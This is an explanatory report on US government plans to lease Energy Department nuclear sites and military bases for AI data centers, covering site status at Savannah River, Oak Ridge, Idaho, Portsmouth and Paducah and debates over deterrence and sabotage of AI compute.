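# AI Data Centers on US Military Bases and Energy Department Nuclear Sites

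## Why the United States is offering federal land for AI data centers

Since 2025, the United States government has offered private companies leases to build artificial intelligence (AI) data centers on federal land. Some of the land is at Department of Energy sites that make, or once made, materials and parts for nuclear weapons, and some is on active Air Force, Space Force and Army bases. If the projects go ahead, some of the country's largest private computing facilities will stand next to weapons plants and combat units, and a foreign government that wanted to damage either the data centers or their military neighbors would have to take the other into account.

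The offers are at very different stages. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear warheads, chose the engineering firm Amentum to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina (World Nuclear News, *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, 2026). The government processes tritium there, a radioactive form of hydrogen that warheads need. The Army invited proposals in late November for nine bases, from Fort Bragg in North Carolina to Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington, and will accept them until January 18, 2027 (Cook, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, 2026).

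In the AI field, "compute" means the specialized chips that train and run AI models, and the buildings and power those chips need. Co-location means putting compute on or beside a military base or nuclear site.

### What developers want from federal land

Training the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, takes a great deal of electricity in one place. A developer divides the calculation among many thousands of chips, which work best on a single campus because they continually exchange partial results. A current chip draws roughly one to two kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, so a one-gigawatt campus can run between half a million and a million chips. One gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Few utilities have that much spare power, and new power plants and high-voltage lines take years to build.

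Some federal sites have both ample land and large electrical capacity. The Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) lists Idaho National Laboratory at 890 square miles and Savannah River at 310. At Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio, the government spent decades enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion, which uses a great deal of electricity, and officials gave the sites' design capacities as 3 gigawatts and 2.2 gigawatts, respectively. Other sites had far less power available. Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, warned of a 100-megawatt limit that a commercial data center would have to share with the laboratory's own supercomputers. The plot at the Kansas City weapons-parts plant had only "residential power and water support."

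Developers also hope for faster permits. DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, listed the chance to fast-track permits for new generation, including nuclear, among the attractions of the Energy Department's sites. Permitting may not be faster, however, because leasing federal land is a federal action that can trigger environmental review and consultation with Tribal nations, which a deal on private farmland would often avoid. Both presidents who have issued orders on the subject devoted a good part of them to shortening those reviews.

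Building on federal land can also limit local opponents' power to block a data center. Cook cites an August 2026 University of Pennsylvania poll in which about three in five US adults opposed new data centers in their area. Opponents of a project on private land can take their objections to a county zoning board, but zoning boards generally have no power over federal land. The headline of WHRO's *Military data centers are sparking opposition* (2026) adds that local leaders "may be powerless to stop them." Near Eielson Air Force Base, outside Fairbanks, Alaska, the footprint of one potential data center includes a military recreation area that families use. The Department of Energy still expects its developers to comply with state and local electricity rules, including those for connecting to the grid.

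The military also wants backup power for its bases. The Army prefers a power plant and a data center together and will discard proposals for a data center alone, Cook reports. The leased site must be able to supply power within an hour of a grid failure and keep supplying it for at least 14 days. New Pentagon rules will require most US bases to run for three months without outside supplies, and a tenant's power plant would help them do that.

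### From Biden's order to four chosen sites

President Joe Biden took the first step on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. According to the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), he told the secretaries of defense and energy each to find, if possible, at least three sites that private companies could lease for frontier data centers. He wanted construction to start by January 1, 2026, and the centers to be fully operating by the end of 2027. The companies would own what they built and pay all the costs, including fair market value to lease the land and enough new clean power to match the data center's consumption hour by hour. They would also have to meet government standards for physical and cyber security, including protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

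Biden listed ten desirable site characteristics, most of them practical, such as level ground, nearby transmission lines and few restrictions on land use. The tenth was the absence of anything that would "compromise a competing national security concern." Biden left each secretary to judge what that meant, in consultation with the national security adviser.

The Trump administration continued to pursue the idea. In April 2025 the Energy Department published its request for information, a nonbinding public call for ideas, and named 16 sites. The department hoped construction would begin by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027. Five of the sites belong wholly or partly to the weapons complex that NNSA runs: Los Alamos, Sandia, Savannah River, Pantex and Kansas City.

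| Site | Main work | Land or power on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | Nuclear energy research, with four working reactors | 890-square-mile site, plots undecided |
| Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant, Kentucky | Former uranium enrichment, at first for weapons; now cleanup | 3,556 acres; up to 3 GW for the whole site |
| Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, Ohio | Former uranium enrichment, at first for weapons; now cleanup | 3,475 acres; 2.2 GW for the whole site |
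| Argonne National Laboratory, Illinois | Scientific research | 110 acres; room for a 1 GW campus |
| Brookhaven National Laboratory, New York | Scientific research | About 90 acres; possible 750 MW gas plant nearby |
| Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory, Illinois | Particle physics | About 110 acres |
| National Energy Technology Laboratory, West Virginia and Pennsylvania | Energy research | About 45 acres on each of two campuses |
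| National Renewable Energy Laboratory, Colorado | Renewable energy research | 11 acres; a 100 MW data center |
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Tennessee | Scientific research and supercomputing | 562 acres, about 100 of them suited to early use |
| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Washington | Scientific research | 295 acres, now the property of the city of Richland |
| Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, New Jersey | Fusion research | 100 MW of existing site capacity |
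| Los Alamos National Laboratory, New Mexico | Nuclear weapons design and other research | About 40 acres; 100 MW ceiling |
| Sandia National Laboratories, New Mexico | Nonnuclear components of nuclear weapons | Two plots of about 9 acres |
| Savannah River Site, South Carolina | Tritium for nuclear weapons | 310-square-mile site, plots undecided |
| Pantex Plant, Texas | Assembly and disassembly of nuclear weapons | 380 acres preferred; possibly 5,700 more |
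| Kansas City National Security Campus, Missouri | Nonnuclear components of nuclear weapons | 50 acres |

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order and signed a shorter one. This removed the clean-power rule and the security standards that Biden had wanted in the leases. The new order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), covers projects that include data centers adding more than 100 megawatts of demand. Trump told agencies to look for categorical exclusions, which exempt whole classes of projects from a full environmental review. He also directed the Interior and Energy departments to offer suitable land, and the defense secretary to competitively lease sites on military installations when the secretary "deems it necessary or desirable." For the bases, he cited the law that authorizes enhanced use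 leases, which are long leases of military land to private tenants in return for rent or services.

The next day the Energy Department cut its list to Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. In *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025), officials called the four well suited to large data centers and new power generation, but did not compare them with the twelve sites they had passed over, which included Pantex, Los Alamos, Sandia and Kansas City. A shortage of power or land may explain why the department left out the last three, but it hardly explains the omission of Pantex. The department added that it was still evaluating more sites.

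The department had thought it could choose partners by the end of 2025, but it did not choose one at Savannah River until July 2026, and then only for negotiations. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) describes a plan for Paducah from the same month.

### The reasons officials gave

Biden said his order was meant to protect national security, support economic competitiveness and keep the United States from depending on other countries' infrastructure for powerful AI. The officials behind the April request cited power, "secure locations" and the chance to work with government laboratories. Trump wrote of technological dominance and prosperity. Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared the effort to the Manhattan Project and also cited grid reliability and lower energy costs.

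In the four documents, security nearly always means protection for the tenant, and the word "deterrence" never appears. The Department of Energy advertised that Sandia's location on an air base "provides added security," and pointed out that guards already patrol the Kansas City plot. It wrote that developing the Oak Ridge parcel "poses no national security concerns." The July 2025 order makes base leases "subject to security and force protection considerations." Force protection is the military's term for keeping its own people and facilities safe. That phrase and Biden's tenth criterion are the closest the documents come to the opposite concern, that a data center might draw an attack toward the base or weapons plant around it.

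Officials may have discussed that worry in private, but according to public documents they chose land much as a commercial developer would, based on power, acreage and speed. The public evidence suggests that any effect of co-location on the likelihood of an attack on American compute would be incidental.

### Why anyone discusses attacks on AI compute

The best-known argument that states will attack each other's data centers also dates from early 2025. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote "Superintelligence Strategy" with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They defined superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argued that a state that alone possessed it might design weapons good enough to overwhelm every rival, perhaps even to cancel out nuclear arsenals. Rivals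 would foresee this and sabotage the project before it succeeded. Since each great power could do this to the others, none could safely rush for dominance. They called this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction.

The sabotage would escalate in steps, beginning with espionage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) remark in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy. The next steps would be covert operations that spoil a training run, then physical damage that puts the data center out of action. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a longer and grimmer escalation in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. It starts with cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut fiber-optic cables, and continues through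 the assassination of researchers to conventional missile strikes. The last steps are tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, then a nuclear burst high over the United States whose electromagnetic pulse would ruin electronics across the continent. Delaney thinks the likelihood falls steeply with each step.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider sabotage a real threat because a frontier data center is an easy target. It holds billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and its size and heat make it hard to build underground.

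Delaney breaks the argument into three steps, with China as the worried rival, and estimates the probability of each. The first is that China expects a superintelligent United States to strip it of nearly all its power (about 70 percent). The second is that China then acts forcefully enough to delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent). The third is that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Multiplying the three gives roughly 25 percent. These are one researcher's guesses, and Delaney admits that the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to act if it expects fierce retaliation. The probability of the first two steps alone, about 42 percent, is the most relevant to siting because it includes attacks that fail to make the United States back down.

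Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended placing AI infrastructure far from population centers, so that sabotage need not kill large numbers of civilians, but they left open what else could be nearby. For readers who would rather live with MAIM than see the United States race ahead, Delaney recommends building in "remote places separate from critical military or civilian infrastructure," which would lower the risk of escalation as well as the loss of life. Judged only by distance from cities, Idaho's 890-square-mile site does well and Argonne, 23 miles from Chicago, does badly. Delaney's criterion would also rule out a campus at Savannah River or on an active air base, however empty the surrounding country.

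Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary, that a state loses about as much by halting its program as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well continue and hope the program survives.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threats are useful even against a rival bent on racing. Such a rival would have to spend heavily on hardening its data centers, which leaves less for research. By refusing to negotiate as the sabotage intensified, it would also reveal its intentions and give other states grounds for stronger measures. Hendrycks and Khoja add that they do not expect any state to press on at all costs against such a response. This concedes part of the objection, because slowing and exposing a racing state achieves less than stopping it.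 To make halting clearly the better choice, the attacker has to endanger something besides the program. A strike on a data center inside a nuclear weapons site would put much more than the program at stake for both governments.

### Denial, punishment, tripwires and entanglement

Deterrence means discouraging an opponent from acting. The two main ways to do it are denial, which makes an attack unlikely to succeed, and punishment, which threatens retaliation. A shopkeeper who fits a steel shutter deters burglars by denial, while one known to take every thief to court deters them by punishment. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) leans toward denial, proposing to discourage AI-fueled conflict by making the whole American AI ecosystem more resilient.

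A tripwire is something placed where an attack would harm it, in order to make retaliation more likely. The small Western garrisons in Cold War Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet army, but the deaths of their soldiers would have made it very hard for the United States, Britain and France to stay out of the war.

Entanglement is a link between nuclear and non-nuclear assets that can make an attack on one look like, or become, an attack on the other. Suppose a bar and a hospital share a power cable, and a vandal with a grudge against the bar cuts it. The hospital also loses power, and its staff, who do not know about the grudge, have to decide at once whether somebody is attacking them.

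A data center beside a tritium plant or a bomber runway could work in any of these ways, depending on its exact location and what each government believes about it. Those factors affect what else a strike on the data center would hit and what the strike would signal.

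## Data centers beside active nuclear work at Savannah River, Oak Ridge and Idaho

Nuclear work continues at three of the four sites the Energy Department chose for AI data centers in July 2025. Workers load tritium for the country's warheads at Savannah River, make warhead parts from uranium at Oak Ridge, and test reactor fuel and store used fuel from the Navy's ships at Idaho National Laboratory. The department invited developers to all three sites in September 2025. By early December 2026, it had chosen a developer only for Savannah River and had not announced a lease there.

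The sites are large enough that a data center could share one with a weapons plant and still be eight miles from it. The distance depends on the parcel, and the Energy Department described parcels much more precisely at some sites than at others. At Oak Ridge it gave acreages and named a road junction. At Savannah River it gave bidders map files with the coordinates of ten tracts. In Idaho it offered an area about the size of Washington, D.C.

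### Savannah River

The government built the Savannah River Site in the 1950s to make plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons. Its five reactors and two chemical separation plants produced about 36 tonnes of plutonium between 1953 and 1988, according to World Nuclear News. The reactors have since closed, and much of the site's work today is cleaning up what they left behind. The site also stores used fuel from research reactors in the United States and abroad, according to World Nuclear News' *Data centres and energy proposals sought for Savannah River*.

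Warheads still depend on Savannah River for tritium, a gas that increases their explosive power. Tritium has a half-life of about 12 years, so NNSA has to keep replacing it. Workers there extract, recycle and purify the gas and load it into small reservoirs that fit inside the warheads. No other American plant does this, and a long stoppage would gradually weaken the whole arsenal.

NNSA also plans to make plutonium pits, the cores whose implosion sets off warheads, at Savannah River. In 2018 the government canceled a half-built plant that was to turn surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel, and NNSA decided to convert the building into a factory for at least 50 pits a year. The factory is unfinished, and NNSA has conceded it cannot meet the 2030 deadline Congress set for pit production, but the plan remains in place. In July 2026 Charlie Hartz, the state representative for Aiken, named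 pit production and the data center together as programs that would keep the site a major employer, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Local groups split on Savannah River Site data center* (2026).

Most of the Savannah River Site is forest. In 2013, nuclear missions and their support buildings took up 14,076 acres, or 7 percent of the site, while 92 percent was managed for natural resources, according to the Department of Energy's *Savannah River Site Land Use Plan* (2013). The ten tracts that NNSA (2025) offered to developers total 3,103 acres, less than 2 percent of the site. NNSA expected to lease about 450 of those acres, according to *Request for Proposals*, a summary of the bidding documents in the procurement database Sweetspot.

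The exact location of the planned data center is not public, according to *DC BLOX Jackson*, an entry in Data Center Map's industry directory. Bidders could negotiate for land outside the ten tracts. Public maps show the tritium plant and the unfinished pit plant near the middle of the site. A circle with the site's area would be about 20 miles across, so almost any plot would lie within roughly a dozen miles of the tritium plant, and some of the empty land is two or three miles from it.

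The site's permit process could move the data center farther from the tritium plant. Anyone who wants to use land at the site must apply for a site use permit, and the site's managers circulate the application so that existing users can point out conflicts. The Department of Energy said in its 2025 request for information that an approved permit might require the applicant to move a boundary, relocate endangered species or leave a buffer around wetlands. In principle, the tritium plant's managers could use this process to object to a nearby plot.

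The department, however, saw closeness to nuclear work as an advantage. NNSA titled its description of the tracts "Peace Through Atomic Strength." According to Sweetspot, the department's Office of Nuclear Energy compared federal sites as locations for data centers with attached reactors, and Savannah River scored well because it had ample land, few hazards and nuclear facilities nearby. A developer that wants to build reactors benefits from neighbors who already handle nuclear fuel.

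The competition took longer than NNSA had planned. NNSA first asked for proposals by December 5, 2025, but did not hold its information day for bidders until December 9. SamSearch's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a copy of the official notice, gives January 9, 2026 as the final deadline. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and large power companies attended the information day, though attendance does not show that any of them bid. Early in 2026, the department's field office manager told ExchangeMonitor, a trade publication on the weapons complex, that officials were assessing proposals. NNSA would not give a date for a decision.

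On July 20, 2026, NNSA (2026) chose Amentum to negotiate a phased lease. The plan is for a 1-gigawatt data center and about 2 gigawatts of generation on the site, first from natural gas and later from nuclear reactors. NNSA did not specify whether the 1 gigawatt covers only the chips or the whole data center, including cooling. Amentum's partner for the data center is DC BLOX, an Atlanta-based developer.

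Generating power is the harder part of the plan because the site has far too little today. Sweetspot lists a 20-megawatt plant that burns wood and other plant matter, three 115-kilovolt lines, and two planned 75-megawatt solar farms. Even in full sun, the three plants would produce 170 megawatts, about a sixth of what the data center would need. Amentum would therefore have to bring in gas. Tom Clements, who directs the watchdog group SRS Watch, told ExchangeMonitor that a large gas pipeline from Georgia would face "significant challenges," and that any reactor for the project might so far exist only as a concept.

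Data Center Map describes the planned campus as off-grid, but NNSA wants it to make more power available to the grid. Both would be possible if the data center ran on its own plant and the developer sold the surplus. NNSA did not detail how that would work, although it refused to consider any proposal without new power generation.

Water should be less of a constraint. The site may take about 250,000 gallons a minute from the Savannah River, or 360 million gallons a day. Georgia Power, the largest water user in Georgia, holds permits for 277 million gallons a day from the same river (Van Brimmer, 2026, *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border*).

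Amentum has no right to build yet. NNSA stated that choosing a company for negotiations "does not constitute a final lease award." The two sides still have to agree on terms, and the project needs permits, safety and security evaluations and other federal approvals. NNSA could also end the negotiations without signing a lease. The Energy Department did much the same at Oak Ridge, where it invited proposals and then turned them down.

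Local officials welcome the project, mainly for the jobs. Environmental groups object to its water use, noise and air pollution. Ben Cunningham, a senior attorney at the South Carolina Environmental Law Project, told ExchangeMonitor it was unclear whether the government would carry out an environmental review. He also worried about proliferation if private companies received "this type of nuclear material." Nothing in NNSA's announcement suggests that Amentum would receive tritium or plutonium. However, reactors for the data center would need fuel, and the level of proliferation concern would depend on how highly enriched it was.

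Opponents have delayed weapons work at the site before. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken environmental law by deciding to split pit production between Savannah River and Los Alamos without properly studying the alternatives. Clements's group was among the plaintiffs. Clements told ExchangeMonitor it was too early to tell whether there would be a similar suit over the data center.

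The project had not visibly advanced by December 2026, when Van Brimmer described the site as a "future home for data centers." Van Brimmer counted 12 data center projects along the Savannah River, with a combined demand of about 6,325 megawatts. They include an OpenAI campus near Savannah, a Google campus outside Augusta and a Meta data center in Aiken County, which also contains much of the federal site. If Amentum builds its full gigawatt, it will account for about a sixth of the total, so most of the region's compute would be on private land, some of it near the nuclear site.

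NNSA may also change the contractor that runs Savannah River while negotiating with Amentum. The current contract, with Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, ran to the end of September 2026 with an option for one more year, and NNSA (2026) opened bidding for the next contract in February. A new operator could inherit a data center agreement it had no part in drafting and have to fit the construction around the site's nuclear work.

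### Oak Ridge

Two nuclear institutions share the federal land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. At the Y-12 National Security Complex, NNSA makes and refurbishes the uranium parts of warheads and stores much of the country's highly enriched uranium, the kind used in weapons. Oak Ridge National Laboratory is mainly a research center, with more than 7,000 staff, a research reactor and Frontier, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Some of its scientists study nuclear materials, but the laboratory does not produce weapons.

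The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) offered two parcels, neither at Y-12. The first is 95 acres where Bethel Valley Road meets Tennessee Highway 95, which runs through the parcel. It is immediately west of Oak Ridge National Laboratory but outside the laboratory's fence. The department reserved this parcel for a data center and hoped the tenant might supply some of the laboratory's computing as early as October 2028.

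The second parcel covers up to 150 acres in an industrial park five miles from the interstate. During the Second World War the government enriched uranium for the atomic bomb there in a plant called K-25. The main building was a mile from end to end. Demolition ended in 2013, and the building's 83-acre footprint is now part of a national historical park. The department presumed that anything built on the footprint would have to convey the size of the old building to visitors on a nearby viewing platform, and it suggested that a developer might build a replica. The parties to a historic preservation agreement would have to approve the design.

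The two parcels also differ in zoning. Local zoning does not apply to the 95 acres beside the laboratory. But private and other nonfederal land surrounds the K-25 parcel, and the department expected a tenant there to follow the city's industrial zoning.

On ordinary maps, the first parcel is roughly two miles from the laboratory's main campus and six or seven miles from Y-12. The K-25 parcel is about eight miles from Y-12. Chestnut Ridge, a long wooded hill, separates Y-12 from the valley where the laboratory stands. A data center on either parcel would have been in the same town and on the same federal reservation as the weapons plant, but several miles from it.

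More nuclear work is coming to Oak Ridge. The department has handed over more than 2,500 acres of former federal land there for private use, much of it to nuclear companies, according to the Department of Energy's *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State* (2026). BWXT, a nuclear contractor, is enriching uranium for national security purposes. Orano plans an enrichment plant for power reactor fuel, and Oklo plans to recycle used fuel. Data center leases often run for decades, so a tenant's nearest nuclear neighbor might well end up being a private company that arrived after it did.

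The department received proposals for the parcels before its December 1, 2025 deadline but has turned them down for now, Pounds reported on August 26, 2026, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. Ben Williams, a spokesman for the department's cleanup office at Oak Ridge, told Pounds that the department would concentrate on completing and signing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. He did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later, saying the department had "not yet decided on future missions" there.

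Williams gave no reason for the change beyond focusing resources elsewhere. Power supply may have been a factor. The government built Paducah and Portsmouth for gigawatt-scale loads, while a tenant at Oak Ridge would have had to negotiate its own supply and pay for any grid connection. The K-25 parcel was also subject to the preservation agreement. Local opposition was growing, and both counties that Oak Ridge straddles had adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers, although these did not apply inside the city. There is no public evidence that being near Y-12 played a part.

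### Idaho

Idaho National Laboratory is the largest of the three sites and has the least to do with weapons. Engineers have built 52 reactors there, and a few still run. One of them, the Advanced Test Reactor, exposes fuels and materials to intense radiation to find out how they will age. The Navy is one of its main users. A few miles away, at the Naval Reactors Facility, workers examine and store used fuel from submarines and aircraft carriers. Some of those submarines carry nuclear missiles, so the work indirectly supports the nuclear forces, but the site doesn't make warheads or their parts.

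On September 8, 2025, the Department of Energy invited applications to lease land for data centers and power plants across about 44,000 acres (*Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, 2025). The first applications were due on November 7, but companies could still apply after that. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE seeks data center proposals for Idaho National Lab* (2025) reports that the land includes the tract where the reactor company NuScale planned a small nuclear plant before dropping the project in 2023. Earlier studies of that tract could save time for a developer that wants to build reactors.

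The 44,000 acres amount to about 8 percent of the site. The distance from a data center to nuclear work will depend on which plot the department approves. Idaho's nuclear facilities are far apart. On public maps, the Advanced Test Reactor is about five miles from the naval facility and about 15 miles from the Materials and Fuels Complex, where researchers work with reactor fuel. A developer could probably find a plot several miles from any of them, which would be much harder at a smaller site such as Pantex.

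*DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg et al., 2025), written by lawyers for prospective applicants, describes a three-part lease with 6 to 18 months to finish designs, permits and financing, one to two years to build, and at least ten years to operate. The Energy Department would contribute no money. It allowed a company to open a data center quickly and add dedicated generation later, and it favored proposals that paired a data center with new nuclear power.

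The department planned to announce its selections by December 19, 2025, but as of December 2026 there is no public sign that it has made any. If it signed a lease this month, operations would start between mid-2028 and mid-2030, depending on the schedule. Even on the fastest schedule, Idaho would miss the department's original goal of having data centers running by the end of 2027.

The delay may not mean that the department has lost interest in Idaho, since applications can still come in on a rolling basis. On December 2, 2026, Erblat and Merzbach (2026) reported in *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* that the department would go forward with those three states as possible hosts in a separate program. Despite its long experience with reactors, Idaho's nuclear laboratory has not secured a place in either program so far.

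### Where the three sites stand

| Site | Nuclear work now | Distance from the offered land | Planned power | Legal status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah River | Tritium for warheads; unfinished plant for plutonium pits | Plot not public; probably within a dozen miles of the tritium plant | 1 GW data center (chips or whole campus not specified); about 2 GW of generation | Amentum chosen to negotiate; no lease announced |
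| Oak Ridge | Uranium parts for warheads at Y-12; research at the national laboratory | About 2 miles from the laboratory's main campus for one parcel; 6 to 8 miles from Y-12 for both | None set | Proposals turned down for now |
| Idaho | Reactor research; testing and storage of naval fuel | No plot chosen from about 44,000 acres | None set | Applications open; no selection announced |

Savannah River is the only NNSA-run production site where the government has chosen a developer. Even if the Oak Ridge projects had gone ahead, NNSA would not have been the landlord, because the parcels belonged to the department's science and cleanup offices. The prospect of a frontier data center on the grounds of a working weapons plant in the Energy Department's program therefore depends on one unfinished negotiation. Williams says the department's priority is to sign leases at Portsmouth and Paducah,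 where the government stopped enriching uranium years ago.

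## Data centers at the closed uranium plants of Portsmouth and Paducah

The largest data center project connected with Energy Department land is planned for the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, near Piketon in Pike County, Ohio, a site the department left off its July 2025 shortlist. The plant enriched uranium from the 1950s until 2001. Developers plan a campus on and around it with roughly eight times the capacity of the one proposed for Savannah River. At Paducah, Kentucky, where enrichment stopped in 2013, a second group of companies plans a 1.8-gigawatt campus.

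The old plants attract developers because they still have the power lines that supplied their pumps, which forced uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. SB Energy, the developer in Ohio, told securities regulators that the lines have spare capacity "in part because of the retirement" of the plant, according to *Route 23, Ohio*, an investment newsletter (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

### The Ohio campus

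The Energy Department proposed in November 2025 to lease 189 acres at Portsmouth, according to its environmental notice *CX-270875* (2025). Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC had leased the land for AI data centers by the end of April 2026, according to a second department notice, *CX-270956* (2026). *SB Energy*, from the trade directory Baxtel, dates the lease to February.

Officials announced the project on March 20, 2026. SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, would build 10 gigawatts of generation, at least 9.2 of them from natural gas, to power 10 gigawatts of data centers. It would also pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission and help pay for cleaning up the site, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick broke ground the same day, although no tenant had publicly committed to the campus.

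On August 17, OpenAI signed up for about 8 gigawatts of "IT" capacity, the power that chips and other computing equipment can draw. The 10-gigawatt figure is for the whole campus, including cooling and electrical losses. SB Energy's filing divides the 8 gigawatts among 17 buildings, each with its own lease (Salley, 2026, *Beyond the PORTS Fence*). OpenAI (2026) expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, largely over existing power lines, and the last of the campus in 2032. Later phases need new power plants and transmission.

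The leases almost certainly run for 20 years. OpenAI and Nvidia (2026) both give that figure, and Cape Fear Advisors takes it from SB Energy's filing, though Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* reported 10 years. If each lease starts when its building opens, the last would end around 2052.

### Who would own the Ohio land, buildings, chips and power

By the time SB Energy filed for a stock listing at the end of August, it had decided to put a substantial majority of the campus's buildings outside the federal site, Salley found. In June, it had not yet decided how to split them between the old plant and private property, Forster reported in *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (2026). The private parcels were mostly farmland to the north and east.

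SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center*, a notice to federal permitting officials, puts the private land at about 2,700 acres for the whole complex. The Permitting Council, which coordinates federal permitting reviews, lists about 1,300 acres for two buildings. The 189 federal acres are a small part of the total by either figure, but the Energy Department calls them "Batch 1," which suggests that it may lease more.

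SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centers, and OpenAI will rent them. Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI computing equipment. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that each generation of hardware in the first 4.25 gigawatts could require about 1.5 million chips and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, so Nvidia evidently expects to sell the chips. The companies have not announced whether OpenAI will buy the chips or rent them from another owner.

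Ownership of the gas plants is the least settled part of the project. In February the Commerce Department named SB Energy as operator of the plants, which total 9.2 gigawatts, according to Power Magazine's *SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2‑GW Ohio Gas Power Plant*. But SB Energy said in a filing that it does not expect to own or operate them, Latitude Media (2026) reported. Another SoftBank affiliate would run them for a company owned jointly by the Commerce Department and an arm of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC), a state-owned lender. A federal share in the plants could give Washington a say over who gets their power. But Cape Fear Advisors noted in late November that SB Energy had no agreement with any government body on paying for, building or owning them.

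Japan is supposed to provide $33.3 billion for the plants, according to the Energy Department, as part of the $550 billion it promised to invest in the United States under a 2025 trade agreement. In April 2026 JBIC signed a loan of about $630 million for an American gas project tied to a data center, and private lenders brought the total to about $1.9 billion. JBIC's *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in United States* (2026) does not name the project, but the description fits the one in Ohio. If it is the Ohio project, the loans cover less than 6 percent of the promised $33.3 billion. JBIC justified its loan partly by citing Japan's economic security, and noted that AI infrastructure can also support "the security domain."

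### How Nvidia's guarantee works

SB Energy must borrow to construct the buildings years before OpenAI pays any rent, and lenders need to know who will pay if OpenAI cannot. Nvidia has agreed to cover part of that risk for the first 4.25 gigawatts. It had considered guaranteeing about $250 billion but settled on a cap of $105 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

The guarantee takes effect building by building and would pay out only if OpenAI became insolvent or stopped paying rent, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. If that happened at a building with a guaranteed minimum lease value of $10 billion, and a new tenant or a sale brought in $7 billion, Nvidia would owe the remaining $3 billion and could then claim it back from OpenAI. Nvidia's exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays rent over the 20 years. Nvidia could also take over a lease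 or help find another tenant, so OpenAI may not be the campus's tenant in the 2030s or 2040s.

Nvidia separately paid $1.5 billion for a stake in SB Energy. It has an option to extend its support to the remaining 3.75 gigawatts but has not committed to doing so.

### How much of the Ohio campus exists

No part of the campus is operating, and SB Energy has never operated a data center. Its filing listed only solar farms and batteries among its operating assets and put the Ohio campus behind two data center projects already under construction. According to Cape Fear Advisors, satellite images from late October and early November 2026 showed cleared land near the first two building sites but no foundations.

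The gas plants are also far from ready. The first application before Ohio's power siting board is for a 1.77-gigawatt plant, less than a fifth of the planned total. The board scheduled hearings on it for December 10 and January 6. The developer hopes to start building early in 2027 and produce the first power in the third quarter of 2028. A planned gas pipeline had no application on file in mid-November. In September, federal officials agreed to extend the Army Corps of Engineers' deadlines for its environmental review and wetlands permit decision.

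Pike County has not reached a final agreement with the developer either. Federal land is exempt from property tax, which Forster counted as an advantage of the old plant for SB Energy. The county is now proposing to also exempt every building on the campus from all property tax for 15 years, in return for payments of $1.5 billion if all 17 are built. Pike County (2026) published those terms for public comment on November 18.

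### Paducah

The Energy Department asked developers for offers at Paducah in November 2025. It made as many as 700 acres available and envisioned three phases that would include data centers and advanced nuclear power, according to a department presentation. The plan it announced on July 29, 2026 relies on gas and batteries instead.

The investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate the 1.8-gigawatt campus. NextEra Energy, a Florida power company, will build and own 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage at or near the site. The companies expect to invest more than $100 billion in private money, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Brookfield is based in New York but belongs to a Canadian group with a parent company in Toronto. Both projects therefore have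 foreign capital, though Japan's government is directly involved only in Ohio.

The campus would draw 1.8 gigawatts from the utility. *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (Tamborrino, 2026) reports that its computing capacity would be about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly a seventh of Ohio's. The department expects construction to finish in 2031, while Tamborrino gives 2032.

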